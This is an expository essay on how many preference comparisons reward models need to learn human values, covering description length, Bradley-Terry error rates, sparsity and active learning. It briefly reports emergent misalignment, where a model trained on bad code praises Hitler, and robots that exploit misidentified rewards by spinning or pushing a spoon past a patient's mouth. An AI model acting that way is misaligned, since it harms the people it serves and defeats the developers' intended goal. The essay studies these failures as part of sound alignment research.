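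Machines may still be able to learn human values. Arbital's thesis concerns what developers would have to write down if the system could not learn from people. Its 1,000-byte specification is 8,000 bits, which 22,000 labels could supply at 0.36 bits each if the information in them did not overlap. The entry raises a different problem for learning, which is that labeled examples may never involve some of the relevant distinctions, leaving perhaps 50 bytes ambiguous.

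### Evolution's narrow channel

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, another LessWrong post, argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a small number of narrow channels. With few channels, a tiny genetic change can alter behavior in a limited way. An observer inferring what drives people would then need to learn a few signals instead of thousands of separate rewards, which the post estimates would take far fewer examples. The post also argues that the inconsistency people often complain about in human values is what one would expect if compression had discarded detail. It expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

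The size of the genome gives some support to the idea that values have few dimensions. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each carrying at most 2 bits, or about 775 megabytes in total. According to a comment under *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, every innate connection in the brain must take up some DNA, and only so many can fit in about 25,000 genes that also have to build the rest of the body. But 775 megabytes is over 200 times the most that the comparisons in SynPref-40M could carry, so the genome's size alone does not show that values have few dimensions or are easy to learn from comparisons.

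Alex Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* gives a different reason to expect simple innate machinery. Genes can wire a face detector to cells in the retina because those cells form in a predictable place. A concept such as death is learned, and probably forms at no predictable place in the brain, so genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Turner notes that even the broad layout of the brain's functions differs greatly in people born blind. One commenter objects that newer parts of the brain learn to predict signals from older, innate circuits, which gives genes indirect access to learned ideas. For example, imagining an armed attacker can trigger bodily fear. Turner accepts that genes may have more access than his essay supposes, but asks for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

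The channel may also be wider than the bottleneck post assumes. The post draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify the steering subsystem's logic. Yet Byrnes's *Intro to brain like AGI safety 6 big picture of motivation* proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits, each learning to predict a different signal from the steering subsystem. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, adopt the same division and call the steering subsystem a high-dimensional reward function. They cite atlases of the mouse brain, in which the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions have far more distinct types of neuron than the cortex, and rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produces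 thirst, itch or nausea.

Their review has not passed peer review, and the number of cell types does not equal the number of values, since many of the specialized circuits control things like breathing and swallowing. Still, the evidence makes it hard to assume that innate motivation has only about ten dimensions.

### What experience adds

Even a very short innate specification would not put a limit on the complexity of adult values, because people also learn values from experience. A comment under the bottleneck post makes this point by comparing the brain to an AI system, which can acquire complicated goals from complicated training data even if its reward function is simple. In symbols, let K(V) be the description length of an adult's values, K(G) that of the genes, and K(E) that of the person's experience. If genes and experience together determine the values, then

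$$K(V) \le K(G) + K(E) + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad K(V \mid E) \le K(G) + c$$

where c covers the rules by which genes and experience produce a mind. A small K(G) leaves room for a large K(V), because a lifetime of experience can be very long. But K(V | E), the description length for a receiver who already has the experience, is at most about the length of the genes plus those rules.

John Wentworth draws the same distinction in a discussion of his talk *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*. He takes the genome argument to suggest that the innate generators of human values are fairly simple, while the values they generate are not. In principle, an AI system with those generators and experience similar to a human's could arrive at values within the ordinary range of human variation. Critics in the discussion point to the difference between Stone Age and modern values, and doubt that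 anyone could tell which parts of biology and culture to include. One notes that even thyroid genes matter, because thyroid disorders change people's moods and therefore the values they express. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) emphasizes learning more than Wentworth does. It argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts that the cortex learns, connected to behavior partly through innate rewards, but describes its account as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

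In these inequalities, the commenter who compares brains with AI systems counts description length only under realistic limits on computation. Without such limits, a short program could simulate the laws of physics and derive human history, but no AI system could run it. With them, the commenter does not expect values to be particularly simple, but expects them to leave plenty of the brain's capacity for other things.

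### One direction for "elephant"

In another exchange under the bottleneck post, a commenter cites research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write bad code also starts giving false medical advice and praising Hitler. One or a few directions in the model's internal state often control the whole change. The commenter infers that a model's understanding of morality occupies a very small space.

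One reply is that such a direction only measures how the model judges whatever it is processing, on a scale the model already has. Models probably also have just one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. In a model with 4,096 internal features, the direction itself takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per feature. Sending it would help only a receiver with the same model, because the model's other weights determine what the direction means.

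The first commenter concedes the point and says the model's conception of goodness lies in the weights that connect this direction to everything else the model represents. A model with eight billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Most of that presumably concerns other things, so a decent approximation of goodness must take up less. The commenter still expects fewer than ten directions to explain most of the variation in how good different actions seem. That is compatible with the objection, because each of those directions could take a very long description.

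People can easily confuse a simple scale with a simple concept. In *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggests that the brain computes how good something is and presents the result as a single quantity. People therefore feel that an AI system should learn what "good" means from a few examples, although the computation that produces this quantity is complicated.

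### Which sense the argument needs

The version of the argument that counts 8 bits for each dimension works only if there are many features, with weights that are independent and unknown in advance. Psychologists' lists of values are too short for this. Schwartz's nineteen values would require 152 bits, which even a small dataset could supply in principle. Using 4,096 internal features would raise the requirement to about 33,000 bits, but only if every feature needs its own weight and the learner has no idea what the weights should be.

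The claim that comparisons could not teach human values to a system that knew nothing else depends on those values having a long description length, and it is very probably right. Reward models, however, start with what a model has already learned from human writing, so for the claim to apply to them, what remains to be specified must still be long. Finding a single direction for goodness inside the model does not settle whether it is, because the model may represent something different from what people value.

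The number of directions in which people's values differ affects whether one reward model can serve everyone and how much a developer must learn about each person. If that number is small, a developer who has already specified the shared values needs little information to adapt to an individual, but specifying those shared values may have taken a great deal of it.

A warning that missing information will lead to disaster could be right even if human values have few dimensions in every one of these senses. For it to be right, the missing component must matter as much as Yudkowsky thinks boredom does, and a system must optimize hard enough to sacrifice it.

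## How many comparisons a given number of dimensions requires

Developers who have a list of attributes and can score any output on each one need to learn only the weights. This is the easiest case for testing the argument's claims that every dimension requires bits and that realistic datasets provide too few of them.

Suppose each output y has a list of d attribute scores, g(y), and its reward is the weighted sum w · g(y), where w is the list of weights. For two outputs A and B, let x = g(A) − g(B) be the differences between their scores. A rater who never errs picks A whenever w · x is positive.

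That rater would make the same choices if every weight doubled. Error-free choices therefore reveal only the direction of w, which is the proportions between the weights, such as candor counting twice as much as warmth. In the Bradley-Terry model, the overall size of the weights also matters because larger weights make choices more consistent, but the size is only one extra number, however large d is.

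### The minimum number of bits

The possible directions of w form the surface of a sphere, which has d − 1 dimensions. Suppose developers want the learned direction to lie within a small angle e of the true one, measured in radians. The directions that close to any given one form a cap covering a fraction of the sphere that shrinks in proportion to e^(d−1). It takes roughly (1/e)^(d−1) such caps to cover the sphere, so identifying the right cap takes about

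$$(d - 1)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{e} \ \text{bits}$$

if all directions are equally likely beforehand. This leaves out a small correction, which is less than 20 bits in the cases below.

An angle of 0.1 radians is a little under 6 degrees. If attribute differences are equally likely to point in any direction, two sets of weights separated by an angle e rank a fraction e/π of pairs differently. At e = 0.1, the learned weights would misrank about 3 percent of pairs. The 8 bits per weight used earlier correspond to a much finer precision, e = 1/256.

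The table gives the minimum number of bits for e = 0.1 and the number of labels needed to supply them. Each label supplies 0.36 bits if raters agree with each other 73 percent of the time, or 0.16 bits if they pick the better answer 73 percent of the time. The number of dimensions in the second row is the length of Schwartz's longer list of values.

| Attributes | Minimum bits | Labels at 0.36 bits each | Labels at 0.16 bits each |
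|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 83 | 190 |
| 19 | 60 | 170 | 370 |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 9,200 | 21,000 |
| 4,096 | 13,600 | 38,000 | 85,000 |

Existing datasets mostly exceed these minimums. The filtered HH-RLHF training set has 70,781 labels, more than three times the minimum for 1,000 attributes at 0.16 bits per label. For 4,096 attributes, it exceeds the minimum at 0.36 bits per label but not at 0.16, while the datasets with 700,000 or more pairs exceed it at both rates. Counting bits therefore does not show that there are too few comparisons to determine the weights of known attributes, even thousands of them.

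### Why the real requirement is higher

Reaching the minimum requires every label to provide as much new information as possible, but labels on randomly chosen pairs provide less. Suppose a learner has narrowed w down to two directions 0.1 radians apart. The two directions predict different preferences for only 3 percent of random pairs, so labels on the other 97 percent barely help the learner choose between them.

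Noise makes this worse, because the learner cannot rule out a direction on the strength of one answer. Suppose the attribute differences vary independently and by similar amounts, and w has length 1. In a large sample, the variance of each estimated weight under the Bradley-Terry model is then about 1/(n p(1 − p)), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a rater picks the better answer. Adding up the d weights gives

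$$\text{squared error} \approx \frac{d}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

At p = 0.73, the squared error is about 5d/n for d attributes and n comparisons. Reaching an angle of 0.1, which corresponds to a squared error of 0.01, therefore takes about 500 comparisons per attribute, or 5,000 for 10 attributes, 500,000 for 1,000 and 2 million for 4,096. These figures are more than twenty times the minimums at 0.16 bits per label.

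The gap keeps growing as developers ask for more precision. Halving the error adds one bit per weight but takes four times as many comparisons. With 1,000 attributes, going from e = 0.1 to e = 0.05 requires about 1,000 more bits. That takes about 6,000 labels by the simple count, but about 1.5 million at the d/n rate.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In their setting, d is the number of items, such as chess players or search results, each with one unknown quality score. If n comparisons are spread evenly over the items, each item takes part in about 2n/d of them, so the squared error of its estimated score shrinks in proportion to d/n. Maximum likelihood, which Bradley-Terry training uses, achieves this rate up to a constant factor. Shah and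 colleagues found the same rate when people give noisy numerical scores instead of choosing between two items, so the d/n rate is not a consequence of the one-bit limit.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extended the upper bound to outputs described by any d attribute scores, which covers reward models in which developers train only the last layer. The bound grows roughly exponentially with the range of rewards. Raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 multiplies the bound on squared error by about 870. Raters pick the better of two very unequal outputs almost every time, so it is hard to estimate from their labels how unequal the outputs are. Zhu and colleagues also proved that the worst-case loss of reward for the AI system that developers then optimize is at least of order √(d/n), so halving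 that loss also takes four times as many comparisons.

The fourth premise looks stronger when each attribute needs 500 comparisons. None of the human-labeled collections described earlier has 500,000 judgments, and only SynPref-40M, whose labels come mostly from models, has more than 2 million. But a dataset with fewer comparisons than this can still determine a good deal. On the same assumptions, 70,781 comparisons would locate the direction of 4,096 weights to within about 28 degrees. The learned weights would rank about 84 percent of random pairs correctly, compared with 97 percent at e = 0.1. Whether that counts as failing to determine someone's values depends on how much the remaining errors matter.

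### Choosing which pairs to compare

Developers can get more from each label by choosing pairs well. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) choose all the pairs before anyone labels them. At each step, their algorithm selects two ways of behaving whose attributes differ in a direction that the earlier choices cover poorly. Because the selection doesn't depend on labels, the same pairs can be used to learn many different rewards. Zhan and colleagues prove that, ignoring other factors, on the order of d²/ε² comparisons are enough to bring a system within ε of the best achievable reward. This guarantee is for difficult sequential tasks, and fewer comparisons might be enough.

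In best-of-N sampling, a common shortcut, developers generate N responses to a prompt and pair the best with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives what a reward model learns from such pairs, assuming the best response is always identified correctly. If the rejected response is an independent draw, Bradley-Terry training recovers the right ranking, but the distances between scores depend on N. When no single response is common, a response that beats a fraction F of the alternatives gets a score of about (N − 1) ln F plus a constant. A response at the 90th percentile leads the median response by 0.6 when N is 2 and by 4.1 when N is 8.

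These wider gaps make each comparison more informative, but a large N leaves few comparisons among middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the main constraint. Better pairs reduce the number of comparisons needed for a given precision, but halving the error still takes about four times as many comparisons as long as labels are noisy and the gaps between rewards are bounded. If the responses never differ on an attribute, choosing better pairs from them cannot reveal that attribute's weight.

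### When the model can fit random labels

With too few comparisons, a reward model can agree with every label and still have learned nothing. The theorem behind this concerns n difference vectors in d dimensions, of which no d lie in a common plane through the origin. Raters could label the n pairs in 2ⁿ ways. Cover and Efron write C(n, d) for the number of labelings that some single set of weights reproduces exactly, and it equals

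$$C(n, d) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{i}$$

In 1826, Jakob Steiner proved how many regions a given number of lines can divide a plane into, and how many a given number of planes can divide space into. Ludwig Schläfli later extended the result to any number of dimensions, and Cover (1965) applied it to machines that learn to classify patterns.

If n is at most d, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so some set of weights fits every possible labeling, even a random one. At n = 2d, which Cover called the capacity, exactly half of all labelings can be fitted. Beyond the capacity, this share falls quickly when d is large. For 4,096 attributes, the capacity is 8,192 comparisons. An approximation in the lecture note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a 98 percent chance of fitting 8,000 random labels perfectly and a 1 percent chance of fitting 8,400.

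A perfect fit to 5,000 comparisons would therefore be no evidence that a model with 4,096 adjustable weights had learned anyone's preferences. Cover also found that predictions for new examples are likely to be ambiguous until the number of training examples exceeds the model's capacity. A new pair is ambiguous if two sets of weights both fit all the old labels but favor different answers.

As comparisons are added, the chance that a new pair is ambiguous falls more slowly than the chance that random labels can be fitted. Averaged over all the labelings that can be fitted, the chance of ambiguity is C(n, d − 1)/C(n, d). For large d and more than 2d comparisons, this is close to 1/(n/d − 1). With ten comparisons per attribute, about one new pair in nine is still ambiguous. With 70,781 comparisons and 4,096 attributes, about 6 percent of new pairs are ambiguous, even though the calculation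 assumes that raters never make mistakes. A learner's answers on these pairs depend on something other than the labels, such as a preference for small weights.

### When only a few attributes matter

The calculations so far treat all d weights as equally uncertain. If the learner knows that most of them are zero, it needs far less information. If only 10 of 4,096 attributes matter, there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose the ten, so identifying them takes 98 bits. Fixing the direction of their weights to within 0.1 takes another 30. The total is about 130 bits, or 800 labels at 0.16 bits each, compared with 85,000 labels when all 4,096 weights are uncertain. If 100 attributes matter, the total is about 1,000 bits. A long list of attributes therefore doesn't in itself require many labels, and the claim that each dimension requires more bits assumes that most of the weights matter.

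Engineers already exploit this in compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from few measurements by assuming that most of its components are zero. One-bit compressed sensing does the same when each measurement reports only a sign, as a comparison does. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, proved the corresponding result for noisy preferences. If only k of d weights are nonzero, the best achievable squared error is of order

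$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{d}{n}$$

For 10 of 4,096 attributes, the numerator falls from 4,096 to about 60.

The method that reaches this rate has to try every possible set of k attributes, which is not feasible. A practical substitute adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues show that the penalty nearly reaches the best rate, with k log d in the numerator, if the attributes are not too strongly correlated across the compared pairs. Without that condition, their guarantee is only of order √(k log d / n). Neither version requires the developer to know k.

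They tested the penalty on reward models built from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model whose last layer reads 2,048 internal features. When they trained only that layer on two public datasets, the penalty raised accuracy on held-out pairs by at least 3 percent. The gain was 0.9 percent when they trained the whole model on one of the datasets, rm-static, which has 76,300 pairs. A smaller model, Pythia-70M, gained about as much.

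On rm-static, the frozen model used about 90 of its 2,048 features after 800 comparisons and about 150 after 3,200. Both sample sizes are below Cover's capacity of 4,096, so the last layer could probably have fitted random labels without a penalty, and it is unsurprising that some penalty helped. The experiment does not establish how many features matter, because the penalty was deliberately half as strong at 3,200 comparisons as at 800, which would let in more features even if the true number were fixed. With 150 relevant features, k log(d/k) is about 390, so the requirement falls roughly fivefold from 2,048.

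Yao and colleagues motivate sparsity with the example of someone choosing a smartphone mainly by its price, camera and interface. But a single reward model has to handle different situations, and people choosing between two phones consider very different attributes from people choosing between two replies to a grieving user. Sparsity also depends on how the model represents attributes. A reward that depends only on candor has one nonzero weight if candor is a feature, but perhaps thousands if the language model represents candor across all its internal features.

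### When the model must learn the attributes too

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory holds the features fixed, whereas the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, could adjust them during reward training. If the features can change, the number of last-layer weights no longer measures how much the reward model has to learn.

One replacement for d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a class of models can produce every possible labeling. For weighted sums of d fixed attributes, the VC dimension is d, which agrees with Cover's count. Mohsin and colleagues' data requirement for learning a reward function includes a term equal to the VC dimension divided by ε², where ε is the tolerated loss of expected utility. This term is the same for binary choices and numerical scores.

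For common kinds of neural network, the VC dimension is at least roughly proportional to the number of adjustable weights. With eight billion weights and ε = 0.1, the term would be around 800 billion comparisons. Reward models learn something useful from a tiny fraction of that number, so it is a poor guide to practice. The figure covers the case where the labels came from any reward function the network could express, but a network that starts from a pretrained language model needs to search only a small part of that range.

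An estimate based on description length also covers reward functions that aren't weighted sums, because choosing one of 2ᴷ equally likely reward functions takes K bits whatever their form. At 0.16 bits per label, the 500-bit instruction about the grieving woman would take roughly 3,000 labels, and the 100 megabytes estimated for parenting would take 5 billion. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger when a system must learn the attributes from comparisons than when it needs only their weights.

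### The figure of 20 billion demonstrations

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* is far more pessimistic. It calculates that learning values with 1,000 dimensions takes at least 20 billion demonstrations, in which case "we are doomed", and that having only 10 dimensions would reduce the number about 200-fold. The calculation uses a formula that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived for a different problem.

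Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine to learn tasks such as highway driving by watching an expert. A good driver weighs speed against distance from other cars, pedestrians and the curb, but Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could write down the weights themselves. Their algorithm records how much of each feature the expert accumulates on average, then looks for a way of acting that produces similar totals. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result is at most ε worse than the expert if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

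$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here k is the number of features, and the discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. Setting γ = 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. With the post's values of γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 21 billion demonstrations for k = 1,000 and 120 million for k = 10.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula does not support the conclusion. Under the theorem, "it suffices" to have this many demonstrations, but the post presents the number as necessary. Even if 21 billion are enough, a few thousand might be enough too. The formula also counts whole sequences of an expert's behavior, not choices between two outputs, and it guarantees only that the machine performs about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward function.

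The post also wrongly describes an ε of 0.1 as a 10 percent tolerance. In the theorem, ε is an absolute loss of total discounted reward. That total can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, so a loss of 0.1 is one thousandth of the maximum. The table shows how much this difference matters.

| Tolerated loss | Sufficient for 10 features | Sufficient for 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
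| 0.1, with γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| 0.1, with γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| 10 percent of the maximum, any γ | 12,000 | 2.1 million |

Even the strong dependence on k comes largely from the method of proof. The theorem requires the feature totals, taken together, to be close to the expert's in Euclidean distance, which becomes harder to ensure as features are added. But Abbeel and Ng also assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the reward is within ε of the expert's if every feature total is. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that matched each total separately would need only 1/k as many demonstrations, or about 21 million for 1,000 features and 12 million for 10 at the post's settings. Having 10 features instead of 1,000 would then reduce the number of demonstrations less than twofold, rather than 200-fold. These figures are for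 copying an expert's performance, which can be much easier than learning the expert's weights.

### Looking for an elbow

The post also proposes collecting people's choices on questions about values, training a predictor on the first N choices, and plotting its accuracy on new questions as N grows. If values have few dimensions, accuracy should rise quickly and then level off. For about ten dimensions, this bend should come at around 150 comparisons, according to the post.

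In a simple model, the attributes are independent, the labels are about as noisy as before, and the learner starts with no idea of the weights. After 150 comparisons, the learner would rank about 83 percent of new pairs correctly with ten attributes and about 55 percent with 1,000, so the test could easily distinguish the two cases. But the curve would bend gradually. With ten attributes, the share of misranked pairs would fall from 17 percent at 150 comparisons to 9 percent at 600 and 5 percent at 2,400, so where the elbow seems to lie would depend partly on the scale of the plot.

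Real data could produce an early elbow for other reasons. People's inconsistency limits how accurately their choices can be predicted, so accuracy on a noisy dataset levels off early whatever the number of dimensions. If the questions all depended on the same few attributes, there would be an elbow even if people cared about hundreds of others. A language model that can already tell a kind answer from a cruel one also has less left to learn. An early elbow would therefore mean that the learner needed few further facts to predict these people's answers to these questions, not that their values had a short description.

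## Why comparisons inform some dimensions more than others

The figure of 500 comparisons per attribute assumes that attributes vary independently and by similar amounts across the compared pairs. In real datasets, some attributes differ in almost every pair, others differ rarely, and many change together. A dataset can therefore contain enough bits in total and still leave some weights undetermined.

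### The information matrix

In the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison gives information only about the direction in which its two outputs differ. If a candid reply and a reassuring one have the same length, the rater's choice reveals nothing about how much length matters. Statisticians summarize what a whole dataset reveals with the Fisher information matrix. For n pairs with attribute differences x₁ to xₙ, it is

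$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^{\top}$$

where p_i is the chance that the rater picks the first output of pair i. The matrix has a row and a column for each attribute. Entries on the diagonal add up how much the pairs differ on one attribute, and the other entries record how far two attributes change together. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the rater could go either way and 0.09 when one output has a 90 percent chance of winning.

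Information in this sense is measured as precision, not in bits. For a combination of attributes u, written as a list of length 1, the precision is

$$u^{\top} J u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,(u \cdot x_i)^2$$

The variance of an unbiased estimate of the weights along u is at least the reciprocal of this sum. If no pair differs along u, the sum is zero, and the weights in that direction can't be estimated from any number of labels. An attribute's coverage is how much the compared pairs differ along it, independently of other attributes.

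### A rare attribute

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons that provide 0.16 bits each, or 16,000 bits in total. That is nearly five times the minimum for 1,000 attributes. But suppose only one pair in a thousand differs in religious language, which matters a great deal to some grieving people. Then at most 100 comparisons can help estimate the weight of religious language. Together they provide at most 16 bits, and some of that information is about other attributes that differ in the same pairs.

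Many of those bits are also redundant. If the replies differ by one unit of religious language in only 100 pairs, and p(1 − p) is about 0.2, the precision is 20 and the standard error of the weight is about 0.22, even if the learner knows every other weight. The learner could therefore easily get the sign of a small weight wrong. If its initial uncertainty about the weight has a standard deviation of 1, it gains only about 2 bits. The weight of an attribute that differs by one unit in every pair would have a standard error of 0.007.

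### Attributes that change together

An attribute can also differ often and still have poor coverage. If the differences on two attributes have correlation ρ across the pairs, the variance of each estimated weight rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

compared with uncorrelated attributes. The factor is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99, which would turn 500 comparisons per attribute into 25,000. At a correlation of 1, the comparisons determine only one combination of the two weights, and the rest stays open.

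Suppose only 100 of 100,000 pairs differ in religious language, all of them condolence messages, and the reply with religious language is always 50 words longer. If length differed only in those 100 pairs, the learner could not separate the effect of religious language from the effect of length. In practice, length also varies in the other 99,900 pairs, so the learner could estimate its weight there and subtract its effect. That works only if length affects preferences the same way in condolence messages as elsewhere. If length needs its own weight for condolences, the 100 pairs again reveal only the combined effect.

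### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

A reward model that relies on the wrong one of two correlated attributes can still predict choices well, as long as the correlation is the same in new pairs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested what happens when a robot optimizes such a reward. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch a patient's itch. For each task, they recorded 324 attempts of varying quality, labeled all 52,326 pairs of attempts using the true reward, and trained a small neural network on the labels. They then trained some robots to maximize the learned reward and others to maximize the true one.

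| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor coverage explains much of the failure. In most of the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it farther back nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, rotation speed was slightly correlated with reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. In all three tasks, robots trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than robots that did the task properly.

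The network received less information than the number of labels implies. Error-free labels on every pair of 324 attempts amount to a single ranking, which takes at most about 2,240 bits to specify. Increasing the number of attempts from 40 to 324 raised success from 6 to 60 percent in feeding, but only from 4 to 10 percent in reaching, and success in scratching stayed near zero. Tien and colleagues found less of a problem in a running task whose reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. In that task, the reward learned from the larger datasets roughly matched the true one.

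Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red, so size and color were perfectly correlated. A Bradley-Terry model trained on 1,000 comparisons ranked 98 percent of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was still red, and 54 percent after the experimenters swapped the colors. When the model used camera images, the swap reduced its accuracy from 83 to 17 percent, so it was mostly judging by color.

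More comparisons of the same kind helped only a little. Hwang and colleagues also trained a model on two tasks at once, and going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised its accuracy on the cube-picking task with swapped colors from 57 to 69 percent. But a perfect correlation between color and size does not always lead to failure. In a task of pushing the larger cube, a model trained in the same way still ranked 99 percent of pairs correctly after the swap. The labels fitted color and size equally well in both tasks, so something other than the labels determined which feature the model used.

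### How comparisons connect outputs

Coverage also depends on which outputs raters compare with each other. If they compare polite answers only with polite ones and blunt answers only with blunt ones, the data show how answers rank within each group but not how the two groups compare. A chain of comparisons can link two answers that nobody compared directly, but each link adds uncertainty. If A and C are linked only through B, the variance of the estimated difference between A and C is the sum of the variances for A versus B and B versus C.

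In a pretrained reward model, a comparison involving one response also informs the scores of other responses that the model represents as similar. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat comparisons and similarities as two kinds of link in one network, and measure the model's uncertainty by the variance along paths through it. They compare generating each response independently with generating a tree of responses that share an opening and then branch. In their theory, the tree gives lower uncertainty when the task is very diverse and comparisons are scarce. Independent responses do better on such tasks when the links between similar responses are almost free of error, and the two methods are about equal for less diverse tasks.

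In experiments with about 20,000 comparisons for each method, language models trained with the tree-based reward model won 65 percent of contests against those trained on independent responses. The win rate ranged from 58 percent for dialogue summaries to 74 percent for conversation. This may be because responses with the same opening share many attributes, so each comparison isolates what changes after they branch. However, GPT-4 both labeled the training pairs and judged the contests, so the result may not hold for human raters.

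Pukdee and colleagues show that when developers build pairs by best-of-N sampling, they can also change what the data reveal by changing which responses they generate. The learned gap between two responses grows with the share of generated responses that fall between them in quality, so generating more responses in that range makes the two easier to tell apart.

### Choosing the next question

Developers can also improve coverage by choosing which pairs to show raters. The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues fixes all the pairs in advance, but active learning uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. A standard rule is to choose the question with the greatest expected information gain. For a comparison, this is the mutual information between the reward function and the rater's choice. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) apply this rule to comparisons and other kinds of feedback in *The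 Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

1. The learner keeps a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability q_k of being the right one.
2. For every available pair, each candidate predicts the chance p_k that the rater will pick the first output.
3. The learner computes the expected gain for each pair:

$$\text{gain} = H\Big(\sum_k q_k\, p_k\Big) - \sum_k q_k\, H(p_k)$$

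4. A rater judges the pair with the largest gain, and the learner raises the probability of the candidates that predicted the answer best.

This is the earlier formula for mutual information, H(C) − H(C | V), with the candidate reward functions in place of the rater's values. The gain is large only when the candidates make confident, conflicting predictions.

The table shows the gain for a learner with two equally likely candidates, one that weights candor highly and one that weights reassurance highly.

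| Pair | Chance that the first wins if candor matters more | Chance if reassurance matters more | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical replies | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| A clear reply and a garbled one | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| A slightly more candid reply and a slightly more reassuring one | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| A very candid reply and a very reassuring one | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

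The learner selects the last pair. If the rater picks the candid reply, the first candidate's probability rises to 90 percent, and another pair of the same kind would yield only 0.21 bits of information. A pair that tests a different attribute may then yield more. In the dataset with 100,000 random pairs, selecting pairs this way could provide the 100 comparisons on religious language with about 100 labels.

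*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses active learning to target misleading correlations. The method combines the model's uncertainty with transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

### Savings on language models

A language model's reward model has too many possible settings to list, so a team at Google DeepMind that includes Benjamin Van Roy gives it several output layers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The team uses this uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), this method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of standard RLHF with 200,000, using a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model.

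Since 20,000 labels carry at most 20,000 bits, reaching that level of performance takes at most a tenth of the information that 200,000 labels could carry. Much of a conventional dataset's capacity therefore goes unused or duplicates information from other labels.

Choosing pairs accounts for only part of the reduction in labels. The system also updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, so raters compare newer and better responses as training proceeds. A small constant added to each training signal prevents the collapse in performance seen in earlier methods of this kind. Asghari and colleagues say that previous work on active selection, on a narrower range of prompts, reported needing two to five times fewer labels. They also project that one million labels would match a billion with standard RLHF, but this extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 prompts they used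 for training.

All the preference labels in this experiment were simulated. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored the responses, and each choice was drawn at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. All the simulated raters therefore had the same values and never overlooked anything that affected their reward. The same simulator also judged the results by average win rate over 1,000 prompts, which could stay high even if the weight of a rare attribute remained undetermined.

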